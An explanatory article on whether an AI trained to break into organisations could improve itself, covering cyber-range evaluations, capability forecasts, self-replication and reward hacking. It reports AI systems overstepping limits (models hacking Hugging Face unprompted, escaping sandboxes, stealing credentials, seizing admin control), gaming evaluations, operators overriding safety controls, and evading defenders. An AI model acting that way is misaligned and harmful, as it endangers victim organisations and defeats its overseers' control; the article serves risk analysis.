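# AI trained to compromise organisations, and whether it could improve itself

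## What is an AI trained to compromise organisations?

An AI trained to compromise organisations is a system deliberately trained to break into the computer networks of companies, hospitals, government agencies and other bodies. It would differ from ordinary malicious software, which does only what it was programmed to do, and from a general chatbot that a criminal has persuaded to help.

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group downloads an existing AI model. It builds a few hundred imitation companies on its own hardware, each with servers, staff accounts and files worth stealing, and has the model attack them repeatedly. Whenever the model breaks into one, the group's training software adjusts it to make the actions it took more likely next time. After some weeks, the group uses the model to attack real companies. Some attacks succeed and many fail. The group keeps records of both and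 hopes the model will improve with every attempt.

### The parts of the case

Compromising an organisation means gaining access to or control over its systems or data without its permission. An intrusion usually has several stages. The attackers gather information about the target (reconnaissance) and get onto one of its machines (initial access). They then try to gain wider rights, ideally an administrator's (privilege escalation), move to other machines (lateral movement) and keep their access even if someone restarts a computer or changes a password (persistence). Finally, they carry out their goal, which may be to copy data out (exfiltration), encrypt it for ransom or destroy it.

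The *model* in the case is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, including computer code and commands. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers set during training. The group could download the weights because the developer had published them. This makes it an *open-weight model*, which anyone can run and train further on their own machines. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

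To attack a network, the model has to do more than produce text. It has to work as an *agent*, which means it issues a command through a tool, reads the result, chooses the next command, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. The software around the model that makes this possible is called the *scaffold*. It connects the model to its tools, stores notes that would otherwise drop out of the model's working memory, and may divide the work among several copies of the model.

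A scaffold is separate from a model's weights, and an attacker can have one without the other. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source scaffold for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems to find weak points before a criminal does. Attackers had used it against organisations without their permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, ARTEX has no model of its own, and users plug in whichever one they like. So however well ARTEX works, it doesn't include a model trained to attack.

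The group in the hypothetical case *fine-tunes* its model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of tasks. This costs far less than building a model from nothing. Researchers call it *malicious fine-tuning* when the aim is to make the model comply with harmful requests or get better at harmful tasks. The group uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training shifts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, but the group needs a *verifier*, a check that reliably shows whether an attempt worked and can be repeated many thousands of times. This is easy in an imitation company, where the group can hide a secret in a file and check whether the model has retrieved it.

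Security competitions have long used *capture-the-flag tasks*, or CTFs, in which the player solves a security puzzle by finding a hidden string. These tasks suit reinforcement learning well because finding the string proves success, so no separate verifier is needed. But a typical CTF tests only one or a few skills, while an intrusion is a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

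A *cyber range*, a simulated network in which people can safely test multi-step attacks, is closer to a real intrusion than a CTF is. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds its ranges with experts, who arrange machines, services and weaknesses into a chain of steps that starts with the first access to the network. Puzzle-solving and network intrusion differ enough that testers report them separately. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, reports continued improvement on CTFs and "significant improvement" on the multi-step simulations.

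The imitation companies in the hypothetical case are cyber ranges that the group uses for training instead of testing. Unlike real companies, they are *resettable targets*, meaning that after a failure the group can restore the starting state and have the model try again as often as it likes. A live organisation usually changes after an attack, if only because its staff may have noticed. Ranges have also tended to be undefended. AISI has noted that its own lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alarm. A model trained in such a range would be rewarded for attacks that nobody was trying to stop.

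### Five cases that are easy to confuse

News reports about "AI hackers" cover several quite different things. It helps to rank them from the least an attacker might have to the most.

The lowest level is a general assistant that has been tricked. A *general assistant* is a model trained to help with many tasks and to refuse some harmful ones. The attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and tries to get around the refusals, usually by passing off the harmful task as an innocent one. In 2026 researchers at the security firm Symantec captured the instructions of an attack agent that ran on other people's models without their consent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reported that the agent's operators had written layers of text to override the models' safety controls and had presented password theft as legitimate development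 work. The capture is good evidence of what the operators designed, but only weak evidence of how well it worked, because Symantec's decoy system did not run their tools.

The next kind is a model with its refusals removed. Its users don't need to disguise their requests, because it no longer declines them, but it knows no more about hacking than it did before. AISI tests models in roughly this state so that refusals don't get in the way of measuring what they can do. Its range Zero Energy simulates a hardened research company with no attack path planted in it. With their safeguards off, two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the administrator's credential for the research network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). No human defenders were watching, and a fault in the range's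 router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An outside group also can't just order a closed model with its safeguards off. Even so, anyone who wants to build a specialist would have to improve on what general models already did with only their safeguards switched off.

The *purpose-trained attacker* is the system in the hypothetical case, an AI whose weights someone has trained for breaking into organisations. The line between this and a model that has only lost its refusals is blurry in practice, because one round of malicious fine-tuning can make a model both more willing and more able to attack. A fair test would compare the trained model with the original model after removing only its refusals, using the same scaffold and targets that are new to both. If the trained model does no better, the training has only made it more willing to attack.

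A purpose-trained attacker may not learn from its attacks. Its weights can be the same on the five-hundredth attack as on the first, and if it keeps no notes, it will repeat its mistakes. An attacker that learns between attacks is a further case, in which what happened at one organisation changes how the system attacks the next. In *runtime improvement*, the weights stay the same and the system does better because of more attempts, better tools, stored notes or a better scaffold. In *training-time improvement*, someone feeds the results back into training and the weights change. Adapting *during* an attack is different from both. Any agent can get an error message and try something else, but it may retain nothing from this for the next attack.

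An attacker at the top level is capable of *self-sustaining improvement*, a loop in which each gain makes the next gain at least as large, without new help from outside. This is a much stronger condition than getting better in every round. Suppose a system raises its success rate by ten percentage points in the first round of learning and five in the second, with each later gain half the one before. It keeps improving, but it never gets more than twenty points above where it began. To sustain its own improvement, a system must keep its gains from shrinking and also find its own practice targets, computing power and verifiers.

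The ladder is not strictly cumulative. An assistant tricked into attacking could learn between attacks, in the runtime sense, if its scaffold keeps good notes, even though no one trained it to attack.

### From the Morris worm to the HACCA

Programs that attack computers on their own are older than the web. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, from a network at MIT. Within a day it had infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those then on the internet. It ran on two families of machine with a particular version of Unix. It got in through a handful of weaknesses that Morris had chosen beforehand, and could not look for others. Morris was the first person convicted of a felony under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. On appeal, the court held in 1991 that prosecutors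 did not have to prove that he had meant to cause the losses.

Worms became far more destructive over the next thirty years without becoming any more adaptable. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, and NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage later that year. Each still carried a fixed set of attacks, as Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out, and so a patch for those particular flaws was enough to stop it. (A patch for the flaw that both exploited had been available for months. Plenty of organisations had not installed it.)

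Guan and colleagues then built a worm without that limit, inside a sealed test network. It carries an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the model works out a separate attack for each machine the worm meets. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 machines. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 of them and copied itself to 20.4. It also read published advisories as it ran and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The researchers had planted common, known weaknesses throughout the network and had given the worm no means of hiding, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would perform against a guarded company. They do show that closing one hole no longer stops the worm, because it can try another.

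The laboratory worm, however, uses a general model rather than one trained specifically to attack, and it adapts at runtime. The researchers put their effort into the scaffold, which supplied the technical knowledge that such a small model lacks.

In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues. The report uses the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, for an AI system that can carry out an entire multi-stage cyber campaign without meaningful human direction, at a level comparable to today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. To qualify, a system must be able to do at least the work of about ten experienced hackers over several months. Ee and colleagues think such systems could be feasible by the end of the decade.

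The definition of a HACCA covers how well a system performs and how little help it needs, not how it was made. A general model in a very good scaffold could therefore be a HACCA. The hypothetical group might well train a model specifically to attack and end up with a mediocre specialist that falls far short of the definition because it needs a human to get it unstuck every few hours.

Ee and colleagues describe two roles for a HACCA. As a tool, it runs a campaign for someone who chose the target and can call the campaign off. That already goes beyond software that helps a human hacker with one job at a time. But a HACCA could also become "a threat actor in its own right", they write in *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article based on the report. This happens if the operators can no longer direct the system or shut it down, and it keeps running. A design flaw might make it drift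 from its objectives, an adversary might subvert it, or several agents might interact in ways nobody foresaw. Ee and colleagues consider this outcome improbable but high-impact. A milder event has already occurred. In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested with their refusals reduced broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI’s AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company*.

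Whether an attacker improves and whether anyone controls it are separate questions. Morris lost control of a program that could not learn. A criminal group could keep control of a system that improved every week, and would have good reason to do so.

### Four claims

The fear that such an AI might keep getting better at breaking into organisations rests on four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

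1. Someone can build it. A group with realistic means can train a model to break into organisations.
2. It would beat a borrowed model. The training yields a better attacker than a general model that the group could have tricked, or stripped of its refusals, for much less.
3. It could learn from failure. Attacks that fail on real organisations leave behind something that makes later attacks more likely to succeed.
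4. Its improvement could sustain itself. The gains do not dwindle, and they do not depend on a steady supply of outside help.

Being trained to compromise organisations, being good at it, learning from experience and continuing to improve are separate properties, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. A group could train an attacker that is no better than a model it could have downloaded. An attacker could learn from every failure and still stop improving within a month. Improvement from one victim to the next also doesn't show that a system was trained for attacks, since a downloaded model with well-kept notes can learn too.

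## What must it be able to do, and what can AI do now?

What an attacking AI must be able to do depends on how much work people do for it. If the criminal group in the hypothetical case rents the servers, pays the bills and restarts the system when it crashes, its model needs only *offensive skill*, the ability to get into a network and do what the group wants there. A system that nobody looks after also needs *operational skill*, the ability to keep itself running for as long as the campaign lasts.

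In their report on HACCAs, Ee and colleagues divide operational skill into five jobs. The system has to set up and maintain the machines it runs on, coordinate its copies, get computing power and money, evade the people trying to find it and shut it down, and adapt when defences change, for instance by improving its own scaffold. Human operators can take over any of these jobs, but a rented server can lead investigators to whoever rented it. Ee and colleagues think this risk may push even operators who are firmly in charge to hand more of the work to the system.

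### RAND's five levels

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ranks cyber operations on five levels by the people and money behind them. Ee and colleagues use these levels to define how capable a HACCA must be.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt, over several days | 1 | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for opportunities, over several weeks | 1 | up to $10,000 |
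| 3 | A crime syndicate such as Conti or REvil, or an insider | up to 10 | up to $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a capable state, such as Iran or North Korea | up to 100 | up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the United States, China or Russia | up to 1,000 | up to $1 billion |

Ee and colleagues require a HACCA to reach level 3, which is where the ten hackers in their definition come from. They chose this level because attackers who reach it are no longer limited to systems that happen to be open to attack. They can run a campaign against a well-defended target for months and do serious damage, as in the 2021 attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Governments also start to take an interest at level 3, because it is enough for high-priority espionage or an attack on national infrastructure.

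These levels measure what goes into an operation, so they are awkward to apply to AI. Much of a syndicate's budget pays for skilled people's time, whereas running a model is cheap. Level 3 also involves ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money as level 2, so an AI could be far better than a lone professional and still be far less capable than a syndicate.

The group in the hypothetical case doesn't need to reach level 3. A system that did level 2 work against a thousand small companies at once could do a great deal of harm without counting as a HACCA.

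### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker needs a way in, often an *exploit*, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The most valuable exploits use *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. AI has improved quickly in this area. AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level security tasks before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

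In September 2026 OpenAI went further and declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The level belongs to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
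- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

Either ability is enough, so a model can be Critical without ever having broken into a company. Most of the evidence OpenAI published for Astra concerns exploits. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws in a browser component.

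OpenAI doesn't fully trust that perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, so Astra could not have recalled them. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while taking it.

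OpenAI was testing its own model, so outside tests matter. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. Astra solved more of the challenges that Irregular had labelled "Hard" (39%) than of those labelled "Medium" (30%), so predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how often a model will succeed.

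Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition, which uses the word "hardened" for both routes to Critical. The most likely explanation is that the two companies have different thresholds for what counts as hardened. The Critical label is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit serious flaws without help, but it doesn't measure how often Astra could get into a well-run bank.

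Most break-ins don't need anything like this. WannaCry and the laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built both got by with known flaws. For an attacker who wants *some* victims and doesn't mind which, the best models already have more skill at finding flaws than the job requires. Open-weight models are only a little behind, by 4 to 7 months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

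### Carrying a long attack through

An intrusion usually begins with getting onto one machine, and until recently AI systems tended to fail at the steps after that. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that researchers had watched agents run irrelevant commands, lose track of where they were in an attack and fail to recover from simple errors.

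Recovering from errors matters because small failure rates compound over many steps. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a model can't retry any of them. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish about one attack in five. At 99%, it will finish nearly three in four. A model that can detect a mistake and try something else can do much better than either figure.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

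AISI soon had access to a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model. It finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. (AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 gave 2 of 10, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* records.)

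Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as three versus six would occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that no model had completed before. Together, the two results are more convincing evidence of improvement than either is alone.

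The models were attacking an easy target. Like AISI's other early ranges, it was undefended. AISI had also deliberately put weaknesses in it, and the models started with access to the network. AISI appropriately concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it network access.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is the one with no planted route. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* says that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI had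 spent five months preparing the range and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. At $168 a run, the $1 million budget of a level 3 operation would pay for nearly 6,000 runs.

When a service resisted the models, they formed a hypothesis about it, designed an experiment to test it, and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The models worked this way for 15 hours at a stretch, which an agent could not do if it lost its place or gave up after a simple error, two weaknesses that the International AI Safety Report had listed.

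AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models may well be more capable than it measured, since a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human adviser might each have improved the results. But the network was also easier than the one AISI had designed. The router fault gave the models a head start, and AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that protects login credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which Help Net Security notes is very unlike most real organisations. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

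So the finding of February 2026 is out of date for an undefended network that the attacker has already entered. The best result in April, three successes in ten, was still not reliable, but 23 in 23 is reliable. The newest models are less consistent on other long tasks. Irregular also ran Astra through ten multi-stage attack scenarios, in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of them, but its average success rate was 59%, more than double the 27% that GPT-5.6 Sol managed.

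### Getting past people who are watching

A real company may have a security team that might remove the attacker. The largest gap in the evidence is how AI would fare against such a team. On Zero Energy, only automated protection software could react to an attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the result is not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also said it is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

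Irregular tested evasion in a set of short tasks, where Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On the short tasks for attacking networks and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% on both, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85%. One set of tasks and two models are limited evidence, and a success rate of about half is not negligible. Still, Astra is much better at breaking in than the previous generation, but seems hardly any better at going unnoticed.

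How much this protects a company depends on whether anyone is watching its systems. The lack of defenders makes AISI's results hard to interpret for a large bank with people monitoring its systems around the clock, but a range without defenders is fairly realistic for a small firm where nobody reads the alerts. Haigh also pointed out that the Zero Energy network may be more secure than many live ones.

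An attacking model needs to avoid detection, because tripping an alarm in a real network may lose it everything it has gained so far. Some steps in an attack allow only one try. Ee and colleagues give the example of taking data out of a network undetected, where a single failure can end the whole operation.

### Keeping itself running

If a person runs the servers, the system mostly needs the offensive skills above. The operator also needs it to attack the right target, which isn't guaranteed. OpenAI reported that in an AISI evaluation that began in July 2026, models from two companies went beyond the permitted systems in 19 recorded events.

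A system operating without a person has to keep itself running. The best-studied part of this is *self-replication*, in which an AI copies itself to another machine and starts the copy. The system then keeps running even if someone unplugs one of the computers.

AISI has tested models on the skills that self-replication would need. Within two years, the success rate of the best models rose from under 5% to over 60%. AISI cautioned that these were controlled tests and that models would be unlikely to complete the whole process under real conditions. A model that can do most of the steps separately may still fail when it has to do all of them in a row, for the same reason that long attacks fail.

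In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could break into another computer, install the software a model needs, copy the weights across and start a working replica, all in one attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, each succeeded in 33%.

Palisade doesn't have the weights of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so the model with the highest figure presumably broke in and installed a different model, not a copy of itself. The Qwen result is more relevant to the hypothetical criminal group, because an open-weight model can copy its own weights to the next machine.

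Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that self-replication would work in a monitored company network. The most capable models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data would create a lot of suspicious traffic. The destination machine would also need expensive hardware to run them. These are strong objections to a worm that uses a frontier-sized model, but they are weaker if it uses a small model like the one Guan and colleagues used.

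On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published replication findings that weaken the hardware objection a little further. Its researchers ran a fairly capable model across a network of cheap consumer devices, and in separate experiments agents performed essential parts of replication in a controlled environment. This account comes from *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter whose text ChatGPT-6 wrote, so the details deserve some caution. The newsletter describes fully independent replication as unproven.

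Replication is only part of operational skill. A HACCA would also have to coordinate its copies, and the evidence on this is thin. An attacker might not need much coordination. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a study of a self-replicating AI worm in which the copies acted as "a decentralized collective of independent agent replicas". Each attempt was fragile, but there were so many copies that the worm kept going. That may be good enough for spreading widely, but it seems a poor way to run a months-long spying operation, in which one copy's mistake could expose all the others.

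The experiments above also did not test whether a model could cover its own costs. A criminal group can easily afford a few hundred dollars per attack, but a system acting on its own would have to earn or steal the money, or take over someone else's computers.

These runs were also short. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took less than two days, and Guan and colleagues let their worm run for seven days. A level 3 operation lasts for months, while defenders install patches, passwords change and hosting companies close accounts.

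### When could the skills come together?

Ee and colleagues tried to estimate when HACCAs will arrive using *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The research non-profit METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, and AISI measures them on cybersecurity tasks.

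By this measure, some parts of an attack are already within AI's reach. In the averages Ee and colleagues collected from real incidents, attackers took about 48 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, about 11 hours to first try to take control of the whole network, and about three days to take data out. These times include any hours when the attackers were asleep, so they aren't strictly comparable with a time horizon. Whole campaigns last months to years.

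As a rough stand-in for a complete HACCA, Ee and colleagues chose a time horizon of one working month, or 192 hours, at 50% success. To find out when AI might get there, they counted how many times the current horizon would have to double:

*number of doublings* = log₂(192 hours ÷ current horizon)

They then multiplied the number of doublings by the time each one takes. METR had measured 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Getting from there to 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or about 34 months at seven months each, which gives late 2028. AISI's figure for cyber tasks was 1 hour 20 minutes in about the middle of 2025. Reaching 192 hours from there takes 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each gives mid-2030.

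Both doubling times now look too long. AISI cut its estimate from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI calculated from METR's data that horizons for software tasks had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Anthropic's figure is "roughly every four months", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

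The starting point has also changed. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 192 takes 3.6 doublings. At four months each, that is a little over 14 months, which puts the date at about the middle of 2027.

| Starting point | Doublings to 192 hours | Time per doubling | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on software tasks: 6 h 34 min (December 2025) | 4.9 | 7 months | late 2028 |
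| AISI's cyber tasks: 1 h 20 min (mid-2025) | 7.2 | 8 months | mid-2030 |
| The same cyber tasks, with AISI's later trend | 7.2 | 4.7 months | spring 2028 |
| Mythos Preview on software tasks: at least 16 h (March 2026) | 3.6 | 4 months | mid-2027 |

(The spring 2028 date mixes two measures, since AISI worked out the 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.)

These dates don't predict when a working HACCA will arrive. A horizon at 50% success means that the model fails half the time, and an attack with steps that allow only one try needs much better odds. At 80% success, GPT-5.2's horizon was only 55 minutes. Starting from that figure and assuming the horizon doubles every seven months moves the date from late 2028 to mid-2030.

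The 16-hour figure is also uncertain, because current tasks can't reliably measure the long horizons that the forecast depends on. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to tell very good models apart. AISI also has too few long tasks. Its longest cyber task takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, partly because success rates without the limit are too high for it to calculate a horizon.

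A more basic problem is that a HACCA needs all of its skills at once, so it can't arrive until the slowest one to develop is ready. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that the tests behind their calculations leave out coordination between agents, staying hidden over a long period and adapting to an opponent. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer as a person would than for software tasks. If evasion stays as flat as it was between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, a system with a month-long horizon for writing software still won't be able to hide in a defended network for a month.

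The one-month horizon is also a guess. If a HACCA needed a six-month horizon, that would add 2.6 doublings and move the date from mid-2027 to spring 2028. With doublings this fast, even a large mistake about the required horizon shifts the date by less than a year. A mistake about whether the trend continues, or about which skill is slowest, could shift it by much more.

These calculations assume a system that works without human help. An attacker who is willing to choose the targets, rent the servers and step in when the model gets stuck can use a model with a much shorter horizon. Failure also matters less to an attacker with many possible victims. If an attempt costs $168 and succeeds one time in twenty, each success costs $3,360 on average, which a ransomware group could easily afford.

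## How would it differ from a general assistant?

The test results so far all come from general-purpose models, so a purpose-trained attacker wouldn't necessarily be better at breaking in. It would differ mainly in what its trainers rewarded and how it responds to orders.

| | General assistant told to attack | Purpose-trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Where the aim is | In the instructions | Partly in the weights, though someone still has to name the target |
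| What training rewarded | Helpful answers, working code, finished tasks, refusing some requests | Successful break-ins |
| Refusals | Some, in the weights and usually in separate filters too | None, if the training worked |
| Skills | Broad | Probably narrower, on top of whatever the original model could do |
| Whom it obeys | The developer's rules first, then the user | Whoever runs it, at least in theory |

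The distinction in the first row is not absolute. If someone deletes the attack instructions from a general assistant and asks for a recipe, they get a recipe. Training on thousands of break-ins changes what a model does by default, but the weights can't specify whom the criminal group will target next, so the group still has to write an instruction, although it doesn't have to disguise it.

Commercial assistants also have safeguards besides refusals, and these are not part of the model's weights. Developers add *classifiers*, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own. OpenAI tested how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with OpenAI's production software and system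 prompt. The figure is preliminary and comes from the company that sells the product, but it suggests that much of a general assistant's good behaviour depends on safeguards that a criminal who downloads an open-weight model does not get.

### Why much of the skill is shared

A programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to find it and confirm that it is real, which often means writing something that triggers it. When GPT-6 Astra used two unknown flaws during a test, OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers, whereas a criminal would have kept them secret.

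A developer can't easily remove a model's skill at attacking systems and keep its skill at repairing them. It can only try to sort requests by their purpose, and the sorting goes wrong. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into its systems in July 2026, the guardrails of American frontier models got in its way, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI had switched off the attacking models' safety classifiers for a test.

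Some skills are more useful to an attacker than to a general assistant. A programmer fixing bugs has no need to hide from a security team for months, although professional penetration testers do practise this.

### What "goal" can mean

Saying that an AI has compromise "as a goal" can mean that it follows orders to attack, that it has a trained tendency to attack, or that it pursues attacks against its operator's wishes. These look the same while the operator wants break-ins and the model delivers them, but they lead to different behaviour when the operator wants something else.

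Suppose the criminal group asks its model only for a list of the servers on a network. A model that follows orders writes the list. A model with a trained disposition to attack might write the list and then try to break into the servers, because in its training such lists usually came just before a rewarded attack. This second model would stop if the group told it to. A model pursuing an aim against its operator's wishes would continue after being told to stop, or would hand over the list and hide what else it was doing.

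A model's "goal" here means the outcome its actions keep tending towards when the obstacles and instructions change, whether or not the model wants anything in the way a person does. One successful attack is therefore very weak evidence of what a model's goal is.

### Why reward doesn't settle the goal

In reinforcement learning, a model isn't told why the trainer rewarded it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

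The group's imitation companies have the same problem. If the model is rewarded for retrieving a planted secret, it can learn to break into companies, to look for files that resemble earlier planted secrets, or to tamper with the program that checks the answer. Only the first of these habits would be useful against a real company, which has no planted secret or checking program.

*Reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, is common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes agents that attack the automated tests meant to check their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least sometimes. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

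OpenAI found in its training records that it had been rewarding some break-ins, although it hadn't set out to train an attacker. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one, so it took full administrative control of the machine and changed the time that way. Training rewarded both agents. This sort of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack.

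### When bad habits spread

Training a model to behave badly in one way can also make it behave badly in other ways that it wasn't trained to. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Anthropic published an experiment on reward hacking in November 2025, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers took a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, gave it hints about how to reward hack, and trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. It learned to cheat, as they expected. At the same point in training, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors, fake good behaviour and sabotage research.

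Learning to cheat led to wider misbehaviour only under some conditions. When the researchers described reward hacking as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Strict instructions *not* to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. One explanation is that cheating teaches a model to defy instructions only when it has been told not to cheat.

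If that carries over to hacking, training a model on break-ins might not make it generally disobedient, because the criminal group would tell it openly that it wants them. The danger to the group would come from cheating it didn't approve of, such as the model tampering with the program that checks its work. But the experiment used coding tasks, and a model trained on attacks could turn out differently.

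In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a reward-seeking model, which it called Hacker-Opus. It took an Opus-sized model and ran large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 training environments that it knew were vulnerable to cheating. Anthropic had not trained the model to attack organisations, but in simulated security tests it broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment it was supposed to work in), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it did so even after describing the target as real.

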